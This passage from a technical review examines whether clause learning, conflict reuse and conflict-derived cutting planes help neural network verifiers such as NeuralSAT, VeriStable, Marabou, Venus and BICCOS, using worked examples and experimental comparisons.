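If the version without restarts learns full-path clauses, those clauses can't prune anything in its single tree and don't affect the choice of splits. It would then visit the same subproblems as a version with no learning. In that case, 38 is also roughly the result for "off, off", and clause learning helps only in combination with restarts.

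When NeuralSAT restarts, it keeps its clauses but also avoids the order of splits it used before. A different order can make a search tree much smaller by itself. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without the clauses would be like rerunning the verifier with another random seed, and would help little. They didn't run that version, which would have separated the effect of the clauses from the effect of the new order.

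The restart settings give a rough idea of how much the clauses could have contributed. NeuralSAT restarted at most three times, each time after 300 branches or 50 seconds. The first three trees therefore took at most 150 of the 1,800 seconds, and the fourth tree had all the remaining time. By then, NeuralSAT had explored at most about 900 branches and learned at most one clause from each. If every clause had 16 literals, all of them together would rule out at most

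$$\frac{900}{65{,}536} \approx 1.4\%$$

of the combinations of phases. Clauses from the fourth tree add nothing to this, because no further restart follows.

This estimate is crude because the average of 16 literals comes from a network in another benchmark, and merging may have produced some much shorter clauses. The combinations the clauses rule out may also take a disproportionate amount of time to refute. Still, the new order of splits seems likely to account for a good part of the 20 extra problems.

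Duong and colleagues also found that, with restarts, the median number of iterations fell by 11% and the median number of splits by 9%, even though NeuralSAT had to begin again up to three times. They take this as a sign that the learned clauses help NeuralSAT search later trees faster, but a better order of splits would also lower both numbers. On the ten fastest problems, restarts only added time.

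### Marabou and NeuralSAT differ in too many ways

The other evidence for clause learning is a comparison with Marabou, which searches over phases without learning clauses. Duong and colleagues tested the 2021 and 2022 competition versions of Marabou. The table shows how many problems each verifier solved, combining SAT and UNSAT answers and including only problems that at least one verifier could solve.

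| Benchmark | Problems | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2021 | Marabou 2022 | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 184 | 184 | 142 | 185 |
| Handwritten digits | 79 | 57 | 55 | 47 | 78 |
| Convolutional image classifiers | 192 | 187 | – | – | 190 |
| Residual networks | 72 | 61 | – | – | 72 |
| The 60 difficult problems | 60 | 58 | – | – | 60 |

The 2021 version of Marabou did about as well as NeuralSAT on the two benchmarks it could handle, but it solved none of the problems with larger networks. On the convolutional classifiers, for example, it stopped with errors. Duong and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's success on the large networks to clause learning, arguing that a longer search gives the solver more time to learn.

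However, NeuralSAT also has faster bound propagation, which can run on a graphics processor for large networks. This alone could explain why it scales better. Duong and colleagues note that a direct comparison on the large networks isn't possible. On the small ACAS Xu networks, NeuralSAT divides the input region into smaller boxes, so its results there may depend little on ReLU phases.

The α,β-CROWN column makes the explanation less convincing. That version of α,β-CROWN learned no clauses, yet it solved at least as many problems as NeuralSAT on every benchmark, including all 60 of the difficult ones. A verifier can therefore solve these problems without clause learning. The comparison doesn't show that clause learning is useless, though, because α,β-CROWN's developers had tuned it for each benchmark over several years, while NeuralSAT was an untuned prototype.

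### VeriStable gained most from stable neurons and parallel search

In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) extended NeuralSAT into a verifier called VeriStable by adding neuron stabilisation, parallel search and a new restart rule.

*Stabilisation* tries to fix phases without a split. After some splits, many neurons have a lower or upper bound close to zero, so a slightly tighter bound would leave only one possible phase. VeriStable picks the 64 most promising neurons and uses Gurobi to tighten their bounds, given the phases chosen so far. If a neuron's bounds run from −0.1 to 3, it tightens the lower bound first. If that bound rises to 0 or above, the neuron must be active. Stabilisation takes a noticeable share of the running time, but it fixes most phases near the top of the tree, where each fixed phase removes the most work.

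*Parallel search* processes up to 4,000 subproblems at once. VeriStable puts both phases of every split into a queue, so it doesn't need to backtrack. This also removes backjumping, one of the two ways a learned clause can help within a single tree. VeriStable still performs the other, unit propagation, in each subproblem.

VeriStable now restarts its search when it has processed too many subproblems or has too many waiting in the queue. Like NeuralSAT, it keeps the learned clauses and changes the order of splits.

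Duong, Xu and colleagues first removed every problem that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB could solve within 200 seconds. They then tested these additions on 51 UNSAT problems about classifiers for handwritten digits. The time limit was 900 seconds, and the average times include problems that reached it.

| Configuration | Problems solved, out of 51 | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 |
| With stabilisation | 6 | 833 |
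| With parallel search | 14 | 713 |
| With parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| With parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 |
| With all three | 48 | 330 |

Parallel search and stabilisation, neither of which needs learned clauses, together account for 34 of the 44 extra problems. Adding restarts let the verifier solve 3 more problems without stabilisation and 10 more with it.

Learned clauses may have contributed to those 10. Each neuron that VeriStable stabilises can make a literal false in an old clause, so a long clause may take effect after fewer splits. But stabilisation could also make a new order of splits more useful, since a good first split can fix the phases of many other neurons. As with NeuralSAT, every configuration learns clauses, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

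VeriStable solved 48 of the 51 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 40, but the benchmark put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage by leaving out the problems it could solve quickly.

### Competition placings say little about learning

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that NeuralSAT came second out of seven tools. In the 2026 competition, it came fourth out of thirteen. The reports on both competitions describe it as a combination of conflict-driven clause learning and a theory solver based on bound propagation. Neither gives the length of NeuralSAT's learned clauses or how often they prune anything.

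Both reports also list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so its clause learning can't explain why it dropped two places. The benchmarks and the competitors had changed. Two tools overtook it, Vibecheck and PyRAT. Vibecheck was new, and Ladner and colleagues say its developers wrote it with the AI system Claude Code in about two months. PyRAT had come third in 2025 on a machine without a graphics processor and used one in 2026. The descriptions of these two tools don't mention clause learning.

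The scoring also rewards tools for supporting many kinds of network, which can matter as much as searching well. Each benchmark counts equally. The best tool on a benchmark receives 100 points, and a tool that doesn't enter it gets none. In 2025, NeuralSAT entered every benchmark in the main track, while CORA entered only nine and still came fourth.

Many competition problems need no case splits. SuperSimple, a 2026 entry, looks for a violation with a standard attack, then runs bound propagation on the whole problem and stops if that fails. It never splits, so it could not use a learned clause. It still came ninth, ahead of four other tools.

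The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, does use failed subproblems through BICCOS, which searches several trees at once. Its wins are no better as evidence, because it also has some of the strongest bound propagation in the competition.

### A conflict stays valid when the query becomes narrower

Verification often involves a series of queries about one network. For example, to find how much noise an image classifier can tolerate, one might ask about a change of 5% to each pixel, then 2.5%, then 3.75%. Most verifiers start each query from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues store the conflicts from earlier queries and reuse them in later ones.

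This is safe only if the old conflicts are still true. Elsaleh and colleagues call a query $q_2 = (\mathcal{X}_2, \mathcal{Y}_2)$ a *refinement* of $q_1 = (\mathcal{X}_1, \mathcal{Y}_1)$ if both concern the same network and

$$\mathcal{X}_2 \subseteq \mathcal{X}_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{Y}_2 \subseteq \mathcal{Y}_1.$$

In other words, the new query allows no input and no undesired output that the old one didn't.

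Every conflict of $q_1$ is then also a conflict of $q_2$. To prove this, suppose the phases $d_1, \dots, d_k$ are not a conflict for $q_2$. Then some input $x$ in $\mathcal{X}_2$ puts the neurons into those phases and has $f(x)$ in $\mathcal{Y}_2$. Since $q_2$ refines $q_1$, the input $x$ is also in $\mathcal{X}_1$ and $f(x)$ is also in $\mathcal{Y}_1$. The network is the same, so $x$ produces the same phases, and they are not a conflict for $q_1$ either.

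But a clause can become invalid when the input range widens or the threshold drops. In the small network from the first section, where $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the clause $r_2$ was valid for inputs between −1 and 1 and a threshold of 2.5. If the inputs may range from −2 to 2, the input $(1.5, 2)$ makes the second neuron inactive and gives $y = 3.5$, a violation that the clause would wrongly exclude. The clause also fails if the inputs keep their old range but the threshold drops to 1.5, because the input $(0.9, 1)$ makes the second neuron inactive and gives $y = 1.9$.

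### How a later query uses old conflicts

Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou, with CaDiCaL as the SAT solver. At the start of each query, the program loads the conflicts from all earlier queries that the new one refines. The search then runs as usual, except that after bound propagation in each subproblem, Marabou passes CaDiCaL the phases fixed so far. If these contradict the clauses, Marabou drops the subproblem. If the clauses force further phases, Marabou adds those phases as constraints.

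The fixed phases include those that follow from the bounds as well as those from splits, so a long clause can take effect after only a few splits. For example, in a smaller input region, the bounds alone might fix six of the neurons in a ten-literal clause in the phases from the old conflict. After three more splits in matching phases, nine literals are false and the clause fixes the tenth neuron. But if the bounds fix any of the ten neurons in the opposite phase, the clause is already true and has no effect on that query.

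Another limit of the method follows from the definition of refinement. If a query is UNSAT, every refinement of it is UNSAT too, so there is no reason to run the narrower query. Useful conflicts can therefore come only from earlier queries that ended in SAT or timed out. A search that ends in SAT may stop before finding many conflicts, and the conflicts from an UNSAT proof, which covers the whole search space, are never needed again.

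### Three tasks with related queries

**Robustness radius.** The first task was to find, to within 0.001, the largest change to an image that leaves its classification the same. Elsaleh and colleagues used 1,000 images of handwritten digits and a fully connected network. The program repeatedly tests a radius between a lower bound, for which it has proved robustness, and an upper bound, for which it has found a violation.

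A query can reuse conflicts from any earlier query with a larger radius. After an UNSAT answer, the program tests only larger radii, so it never reuses that query's conflicts. All reused conflicts therefore come from queries where it found a violation or ran out of time.

The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speedup. The program found the radius in time for 185 images, up from 160. Each method left more than 800 of the 1,000 images unsolved.

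**Input splitting.** If a query takes too long, a verifier can cut the input region in half and try each half separately. Each half is a refinement of the original query, so the verifier can reuse all the conflicts it found before time ran out. Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on queries that arose while training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking system with four inputs. The verifier had 5 seconds for its first attempt at each query, and each division of the region increased the limit by half.

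Of the 680 queries, 189 needed no division, so Elsaleh and colleagues left them out. On the other 491, conflict reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speedup. Marabou solved all 491 with conflict reuse and 489 without it.

**Feature sets.** The third task was to find a small set of pixels that explains why a network assigned a traffic sign to a particular class. If these pixels keep their original values, the class stays the same whatever values the others take. The program frees groups of pixels and checks whether the class can now change. If it can, or if time runs out, the program fixes some of the pixels again, which makes the new query a refinement of the previous one.

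Conflict reuse reduced the average size of the final set only slightly, from 848.5 pixels to 844.2 (0.5%). For about the first 20 seconds, the two methods performed similarly, and the one without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead because recording conflicts takes time. After that, the method with reuse usually reached small sets sooner.

These averages cover only 70 of the 1,000 images that Elsaleh and colleagues tried. For the other 930, none of the queries that ended in SAT or timed out had produced a conflict, so there was nothing to reuse.

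### Most recorded conflicts have no effect

Elsaleh and colleagues also counted how often the old conflicts closed a subproblem or fixed a phase. The table gives averages per task.

| Task | Conflicts recorded | Subproblems closed or phases fixed | Conflicts recorded for each effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | 107.4 | 8.2 | 13 |
| Input splitting | 7.9 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Feature sets | 92.1 | 2.3 | 40 |

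The same clause can be used several times, so the share of conflicts that were ever useful may be even lower than these ratios suggest. Input splitting had the best ratio, possibly because each new region is half of the previous one, so many of the same combinations of phases recur in the search.

A few effects can save a lot of time because a single phase fixed near the top of a tree can remove a large part of the search. With input splitting, fixing a phase can also let a query finish just before its time limit, which avoids two further queries with longer limits. In the robustness task, the program saved 82 seconds with 8.2 effects, or about 10 seconds per effect. In input splitting, it saved about 24 seconds per effect.

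Some of the time saved may not come from reusing conflicts. Elsaleh and colleagues also let Marabou keep the encoded network in memory between queries and change only the input and output constraints, and they don't say whether the version without conflict reuse did this too. If it didn't, the difference would matter most in input splitting, where the first attempts last only a few seconds.

Even so, these experiments isolate the effect of recorded conflicts better than NeuralSAT's do. Both versions use the same verifier and the same rule for choosing splits, and the counts show directly that old conflicts closed subproblems and fixed phases.

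Elsaleh and colleagues expect that shorter conflicts would be useful more often and would take the SAT solver less time to process, but they leave this for future work. PICID already extracts shorter conflicts from Marabou's proofs, so the two methods could in principle work together.

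## Do learned conflicts work better as linear inequalities?

A learned clause propagates only once all but one of its literals are false, but the same conflict written as a linear inequality can tighten the relaxation before the search has split on any of the neurons involved.

Such an inequality is a *cutting plane*, or cut. Every true solution satisfies it, but it excludes some of the false solutions that the relaxation allows.

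### From a conflict to a cut

Let the indicator $r_i$ again be 1 if neuron $i$ is active and 0 if it is inactive, and suppose a conflict consists of active phases for the neurons in a set $A$ and inactive phases for those in a set $I$. An input that produced all these phases would give

$$\sum_{i\in A} r_i + \sum_{i\in I} (1-r_i) = |A| + |I|,$$

because every term on the left would be 1. The conflict means that no violating input does this. Since each term is either 0 or 1, at least one term must be 0, so the left side is at most $|A|+|I|-1$. Cancelling $|I|$ from both sides leaves the cut

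$$\sum_{i\in A} r_i - \sum_{i\in I} r_i \le |A| - 1.$$

For example, if neurons 1 and 2 cannot both be active while neuron 3 is inactive, the cut is $r_1 + r_2 - r_3 \le 1$. As long as the indicators are 0 or 1, this is equivalent to the clause $\neg r_1 \lor \neg r_2 \lor r_3$.

The two differ once the indicators can take fractional values. To bring the indicators into the relaxation, the verifier replaces the upper edge of each neuron's triangle with

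$$h \le u\,r, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1-r), \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

The first constraint forces the output $h$ to 0 when $r=0$, and the second forces $h$ to equal $z$ when $r=1$. If $r$ can take any value from 0 to 1, these constraints allow the same values of $z$ and $h$ as the triangle, so the indicators don't tighten the bound by themselves. But they link the neurons' outputs to the cuts, because an output near its upper bound $u$ requires an indicator near 1.

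### A tighter bound without any splits

Take the small network from the first section and add a constant of −1 to each neuron:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2 - 1, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Both inputs again lie between −1 and 1, and the query is whether $y$ can reach 1.25. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie in $[-3,1]$, so the triangles give

$$y \le \frac{z_1+3}{4} + \frac{z_2+3}{4} = 0.5x_1 + 1 \le 1.5.$$

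This leaves the query open. The relaxation reaches 1.5 at the input $(1,0)$ by setting both outputs and both indicators to 0.75.

If both neurons are active, however, $y = z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1 - 2$, which is never above 0. The two active phases are therefore a conflict, and the cut is $r_1 + r_2 \le 1$. Since $u = 1$ for both neurons, $h_1 \le r_1$ and $h_2 \le r_2$, so

$$y \le r_1 + r_2 \le 1.$$

The query is UNSAT, and the bound is now exact, because the input $(1,1)$ gives $y = 1$.

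The verifier has to find the conflict before it can use the cut. Suppose it first splits on a third neuron that turns out not to matter, finds the conflict in the branch where that neuron is active, and drops the third neuron from the conflict. In the other branch, it has not yet split on neuron 1 or 2. What happens there depends on what it has stored:

- With the cut, the branch closes immediately.
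- With the clause $\neg r_1 \lor \neg r_2$, the verifier has to split on neuron 1 first. If neuron 1 is inactive, $y = h_2 \le 1$. If it is active, unit propagation makes neuron 2 inactive, and $y = h_1 \le 1$.
- With neither, it needs two splits. Making neuron 1 active still leaves a bound of 1.5 if the verifier keeps the original range for $z_2$.

Longer cuts are weaker. A cut from $k$ active phases requires the indicators to add up to at most $k-1$, so it still allows a relaxed solution in which they all equal $1 - 1/k$, or 0.9 for $k=10$. In the example, both indicators were 0.75, and a cut on four neurons with that value would not have excluded the relaxed solution.

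Zhou and colleagues prove that if one conflict contains another, the cut from the smaller conflict implies the cut from the larger one. For instance, $r_1 + r_2 \le 1$ and $r_3 \le 1$ imply $r_1 + r_2 + r_3 \le 2$. So shortening conflicts is as important for cuts as for clauses.

### Venus finds implications without waiting for a conflict

Verifiers used such inequalities before they learned them from failed subproblems. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) presented Venus, which encodes a query as a mixed-integer program and solves it with Gurobi. Venus looks for *dependencies*, in which one neuron's phase determines another's.

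In their example, a neuron $c$ has the input $z_c = h_a - h_b$, where $h_a$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_b$ between 0 and 1, so $z_c$ lies between −1 and 2. If neuron $b$ is inactive, $h_b = 0$ and $z_c$ is at least 0, so neuron $c$ must be active. The resulting cut is $r_b + r_c \ge 1$. A verifier could also learn this cut from the conflict "$b$ and $c$ both inactive", but Venus derives it from the bounds alone.

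For two neurons in the same layer, Venus computes the range of each neuron's pre-activation when the other's is exactly 0. If both ranges lie below 0, for instance, the two neurons cannot both be active.

Venus does this during Gurobi's search, because the phases already fixed tighten the bounds and reveal more dependencies. But a dependency found this way may hold only under those phases, so Venus includes them in the cut. If neuron $d$ was active at the time, the cut becomes

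$$r_b + r_c + (1 - r_d) \ge 1,$$

which is automatically true wherever $d$ is inactive. Like a full-path clause, such a cut has no effect in other branches. Unlike a full-path clause, it concerns a subproblem that is still open, so it can help there.

Botoeva and colleagues tested dependency cuts on 100 robustness queries about a digit classifier with two layers of 512 neurons. Adding the cuts to the plain mixed-integer program lowered the average time from 38.2 to 25.8 seconds on the queries that every configuration solved. Both configurations solved 98 queries.

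Finding dependencies takes time, and too many cuts slow down the solver. Venus worked best when it ran the dependency analysis at about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities during Gurobi's search. Botoeva and colleagues switched the analysis off for the ACAS Xu networks, where Venus relied on dividing the input region instead.

### GCP-CROWN brings cuts into bound propagation

Venus needs a linear programming solver to use its cuts, which makes it slow on large networks. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) removed this requirement with GCP-CROWN. GCP-CROWN extends β-CROWN's bound propagation to accept any linear inequality on the inputs, outputs and indicators of neurons in any layers, and it runs on a graphics processor.

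GCP-CROWN gives each cut a multiplier that is at least 0. In the example above, let $\lambda$ be the multiplier for the cut $r_1 + r_2 \le 1$. Every true solution has $1 - r_1 - r_2 \ge 0$, so adding $\lambda$ times this quantity to $y$ can only raise it:

$$y \le h_1 + h_2 + \lambda\,(1 - r_1 - r_2) \le (1-\lambda)(h_1 + h_2) + \lambda.$$

The second step uses $h_1 \le r_1$ and $h_2 \le r_2$. Since the triangles allow $h_1 + h_2$ to reach 1.5, the bound is $1.5 - 0.5\lambda$ for $\lambda$ up to 1. It falls from 1.5 at $\lambda = 0$ to 1 at $\lambda = 1$, and a larger $\lambda$ loosens it again.

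Every nonnegative multiplier gives a sound bound, so the verifier can improve the multipliers with gradient steps and stop at any time. If it stops too early, it gets only part of the benefit of the cut. Unit propagation, when it applies, fixes the phase exactly and takes almost no time.

GCP-CROWN gets general-purpose cuts from CPLEX, a commercial mixed-integer solver, rather than deriving them from failed subproblems. Zhang and colleagues switch off CPLEX's branching and let it generate cuts for the original problem, before any splits, so the cuts are valid in every branch. CPLEX runs on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU, and the verifier collects new cuts as they arrive.

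On the oval20 benchmark, which has three image classifiers with 100 queries each, β-CROWN left five queries unsolved after an hour. GCP-CROWN solved all 300. On the first network, the average time fell from 118 to 4 seconds, but each unsolved query counted as 3,600 seconds, so the three that β-CROWN left unsolved account for 108 of the 118 seconds.

The method depends on CPLEX producing cuts in time. Zhou and colleagues found that CPLEX could not solve even the first linear program within 200 seconds on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet image classifiers with up to about 31 million parameters, so GCP-CROWN received no cuts and worked like β-CROWN.

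### How BICCOS shortens a conflict

BICCOS replaces or supplements the solver-made cuts with cuts from the search itself. Since a full-path cut would be redundant in its own tree, BICCOS tries to shorten each conflict first. After a subproblem turns out to be UNSAT, it takes these steps:

1. **Score the splits.** The verifier has stored the bound at every node on the path. The influence score of a split is the improvement in the bound when the search added that split.
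2. **Check the multipliers.** BICCOS keeps every split whose multiplier in β-CROWN is positive, because that constraint contributed to the bound.
3. **Drop weak splits.** Among the splits with a multiplier of 0, it drops those with low influence scores. In the experiments, the threshold was the lower half of the scores.
4. **Verify again.** It recomputes the bound with only the remaining splits and the cuts found so far. If the bound still excludes a violation, the remaining splits are a conflict, and BICCOS adds the corresponding cut. If not, it adds nothing.
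5. **Merge cuts.** It combines pairs of cuts where possible. For example, $r_1 + r_2 \le 1$ and $r_1 - r_2 \le 0$ add up to $2r_1 \le 1$. Since $r_1$ must be 0 or 1, it must be 0, so neuron 1 is inactive. The merged cut is stronger than the original pair, which allows both indicators to be 0.5.

Step 4 is necessary because a zero multiplier doesn't prove that a split was irrelevant. Splitting on a neuron constrains its input and replaces its triangle with an exact line, but the multiplier measures only the effect of the constraint. PICID doesn't need this check because it derives its conflict from a complete proof of infeasibility.

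BICCOS can repeat the procedure on the shortened conflict, but Zhou and colleagues used only one round, and only during the first 40 iterations of the search. With their settings, a cut therefore keeps at least about half the splits on the path. For example, a conflict with 6 splits might shrink to 3, which would exclude one in eight combinations of phases, while one with 20 might shrink to 10, which would exclude about one in a thousand.

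This is why BICCOS searches breadth-first, taking the subproblems nearest the root first. Failed paths there are short, so the cuts made from them are short too. In β-CROWN, the search order doesn't change the total work, because branches don't share information.

The cuts also required a change to GCP-CROWN. Its original bound formula did not allow for cuts on indicators that branching had already fixed, and could have given incorrect results. Zhou and colleagues adapted the formula to account for these indicators, so that thousands of subproblems can share one list of cuts, because rewriting every cut for every subproblem would take too long.

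### Searching several trees at once

A cut that is redundant in its own tree can still help in another. BICCOS uses this in a preliminary stage called *multi-tree search*, which starts several shallow trees with different splits and shares the cuts among them. A cut from one tree may close a subproblem in another, and that closed subproblem then produces a new cut.

In the experiments, this stage lasted five rounds. In each round, BICCOS split the 50 most promising subproblems in several ways to create 400 new ones. After the last round, it kept all the cuts but only the tree it had expanded most often, and continued with the ordinary search.

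NeuralSAT's restarts rely on the same principle, but NeuralSAT builds its trees one after another. BICCOS first builds several small trees, while the failed paths are still short. This takes about 2 to 10 seconds, which can be longer than an easy query needs in total.

### Results against the same verifier without cuts

Zhou and colleagues ran every configuration in α,β-CROWN with the same rule for choosing splits, so their comparison is much better controlled than those between NeuralSAT and Marabou. The table gives the number of queries verified, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of 200 images verified. CNN-B-Adv is a CIFAR-10 image classifier trained to resist small changes to its inputs.

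| Benchmark | No cuts | Solver-made cuts | Inferred cuts | Inferred cuts and multi-tree search | Automatic choice | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (200 queries) | 119 | 119 | 125 | 123 | 125 | 168 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200) | 135 | 134 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 157 |
| oval22 (30) | 20 | 25 | 22 | 21 | 26 | 29 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 49.0% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 54.5% | 65.0% |

"Inferred cuts" are the shortened conflicts from failed subproblems. Whether the automatic configuration adds multi-tree search, solver-made cuts or both depends on the size of the network and the query. The upper limit excludes queries with a known violation, so no verifier could prove more.

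On the two benchmarks with large networks, the whole gain comes from inferred cuts, since CPLEX produced none. The gains of six and five queries are modest compared with the 49 and 22 that were still open below the upper limit, so most of the difficult queries remain unsolved.

On oval22, solver-made cuts add five queries by themselves, inferred cuts add two, and the automatic configuration adds six, raising the total from 20 to 26. Most of that rise is therefore not evidence for learning from conflicts. On CNN-B-Adv, inferred cuts do better than solver-made cuts and account for 4.5 of the 7 percentage points.

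Multi-tree search makes little difference to the number of queries solved. It adds one image, or half a percentage point, on CNN-B-Adv, but solves two fewer queries on CIFAR-100 and one fewer on oval22. Zhou and colleagues credit it with raising CNN-B-Adv to 54.5%, but in their ablation, multi-tree search with inferred cuts reaches 52.5%. The 54.5% comes from the automatic configuration, which probably also used solver-made cuts, since it produced about twice as many cuts as the configuration with only inferred cuts.

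### Fewer subproblems, in most cases

Zhou and colleagues also counted the cuts and the subproblems visited for the queries that needed branch and bound. The table gives the average number of subproblems, with the average number of cuts in brackets.

| Benchmark | No cuts | Solver-made cuts | Inferred cuts | Inferred cuts and multi-tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1,886 | 1,884 (0) | 1,465 (129) | 892 (148) |
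| Tiny ImageNet | 907 | 809 (0) | 903 (135) | 897 (169) |
| oval | 36,299 | 13,182 (5,635) | 10,589 (148) | 7,378 (135) |
| CNN-B-Adv | 18,106 | 17,310 (274) | 9,804 (163) | 9,013 (199) |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 1,566 | 18,271 (603) | 26,609 (154) | 8,254 (144) |

On CNN-B-Adv, about 160 inferred cuts nearly halved the number of subproblems. On the oval benchmark, about 150 inferred cuts were associated with a larger reduction than more than 5,600 solver-made cuts. A few short conflicts can therefore have a large effect, unlike the many stored clauses that had no effect in Elsaleh and colleagues' experiments.

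The opposite appears to happen on CNN-A-Mix-4, another image classifier, where the average number of subproblems is 17 times as high as before. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cuts may help less on some models. Another likely reason is that each average covers only the queries that the configuration verified. Inferred cuts raised the share of verified images from 51% to 55% on this network, and the additional images were probably hard ones that needed very large searches.

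The same effect makes the reductions elsewhere difficult to interpret. On the oval benchmark, inferred cuts led to fewer subproblems than solver-made cuts but verified three fewer queries, so their average may leave out some of the hardest queries. Counting subproblems only on queries that every configuration solved would have avoided this problem.

Shortening the conflicts took an extra 3 to 20 seconds on the hard queries in each benchmark. With a short time limit, the search may end before the cuts have saved that much time.

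Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the inferred cuts help without α,β-CROWN's fast bounds, by giving them to an ordinary mixed-integer solver and comparing it with Venus2, a later version of Venus. The solver with BICCOS's cuts was faster on all four benchmarks, even though Venus2 also splits on ReLUs to create several easier programs. But BICCOS first had to run its own search to find the cuts.

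### Is this better than clause learning?

Zhou and colleagues list two differences between BICCOS and CDCL. The first is that BICCOS can use a conflict to tighten bounds, as in the example with $r_1 + r_2 \le 1$. BICCOS has this advantage over every clause-learning verifier discussed so far.

The second is that CDCL treats each ReLU as a Boolean variable, so it cannot fully use bound propagation to shorten its conflicts. This describes NeuralSAT well, but it is less accurate for Planet, DeepCDCL and the later PICID, which all use the network's arithmetic to shorten their clauses.

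The experiments don't show how much the inequality itself contributes, because no configuration used BICCOS's shortened conflicts only as clauses, for unit propagation and for closing subproblems. Using them that way might have produced some of the gain without adding anything to the relaxation. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the conflicts learned by a CDCL verifier could easily become cuts, but leave this for future work. PICID's shortened conflicts would be natural candidates.

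BICCOS relies on neurons that are linear in each phase, so it would need an extension to handle other activation functions. Zhou and colleagues add that its benefit can vary with the network's structure. When BICCOS finds no useful cuts, it works like ordinary branch and bound but spends extra time looking for them.

### Using a branch's own splits instead

In the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the developers of α,β-CROWN still list both GCP-CROWN and BICCOS among the techniques that tighten the tool's bounds. For smaller networks, the tool can also pass the whole query to a mixed-integer solver, along with the tight bounds it computes by propagation.

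A newer method, *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), uses information from the search in another way. It is motivated by the fact that verifiers usually compute the bounds of hidden neurons once, at the beginning, and don't update them after each split. In one of the paper's examples, recomputing them fully could take 10 seconds per subproblem.

*Clip-and-Verify* turns each split into a linear constraint on the network's inputs and uses these constraints in two ways. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the box of possible inputs and updates the neurons' bounds for the smaller box, which took 0.3 seconds instead of 10 in the same example. *Complete clipping* tightens the bounds of selected neurons directly from the constraints, without first replacing the remaining region with a box.

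In the network with $z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2 - 1$, activating neuron 1 requires $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$. Since neither input exceeds 1, both must be at least 0. Then $z_2$ is at most $1 - 0 - 1 = 0$, so neuron 2 is inactive. Clipping proves the query UNSAT with one split, as the learned clause did, but without first having to learn from a conflict.

The information also stays within the branch, so the verifier repeats the calculation if neuron 1 becomes active in another part of the tree. BICCOS, by contrast, learns only from failed subproblems but applies the result throughout the tree.

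Zhou, Chavez and colleagues compared the two methods on the same hardware, which differed from the hardware in the original BICCOS experiments.

| Benchmark | Neither | BICCOS | Clipping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 |
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 47.0% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 51.5% |

On all four benchmarks, BICCOS gained less in the new comparison than in the original experiments. On CIFAR-100, it solved two additional queries instead of six. On Tiny ImageNet, it had originally halved the average time, but now it took slightly longer than the verifier without cuts (9.7 seconds versus 8.7), so the cuts may not have caused the earlier speedup. On oval22, it solved no more queries than the solver-made cuts had in the original experiments.

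Clipping did better than BICCOS on the two benchmarks with large networks. BICCOS did better on the other two, but there it may also have used solver-made cuts. So on the large-network benchmarks, which best isolate the effect of learning from conflicts, tighter bounds within each branch helped more than cuts from other branches.

But the cuts still helped after clipping had tightened the bounds. On CIFAR-100, they let the verifier with clipping verify five more queries, and the one without clipping only two more. This may be because clipping lets subproblems fail sooner. It reduced the average number of subproblems per verified query on that benchmark from 1,536 to 153, so the failed paths were probably shorter, which would give BICCOS shorter conflicts to turn into cuts.

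## Did conflict analysis help mixed-integer programming?

Researchers in mixed-integer programming tried something similar about ten years before Planet. A mixed-integer program optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Solvers use branch and bound. They drop the whole-number restriction, solve the resulting linear program, and branch on a restricted variable that has a fractional value in the solution.

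A ReLU verification query becomes a mixed-integer program when each neuron has an indicator $r_i$ that must be 0 or 1. Branching on $r_i$ then splits the query into two cases, one where the ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. Mixed-integer solvers already had strong relaxations, as network verifiers do today, before researchers added conflict analysis to them.

In *Constraint Integer Programming* (2007), Achterberg adapted conflict analysis from SAT for SCIP, an open-source solver he wrote. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Shields independently developed the same generalisation. At the time, the leading solvers seemed to discard failed subproblems without learning from them.

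### A linear program fails as a whole

In a SAT solver, a conflict starts from one false clause. In mixed-integer programming, a subproblem almost always fails either because its linear program has no solution or because the linear program's bound shows that the subproblem can't contain anything better than the best solution found so far. In both cases, the reason for the failure is a set of multipliers, called a dual solution, that may involve many constraints and variable bounds at once.

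Mixed-integer solvers also search in a different order. In *Improving Conflict Analysis in MIP Solvers by Pseudo-Boolean Reasoning*, Mexi, Berthold and colleagues (2023) point out that SAT solvers search depth-first, while mixed-integer solvers pick the most promising open subproblem anywhere in the tree. They argue that this makes it harder to benefit from conflicts, so conflict analysis plays only a supporting role in mixed-integer programming, although it is crucial for SAT.

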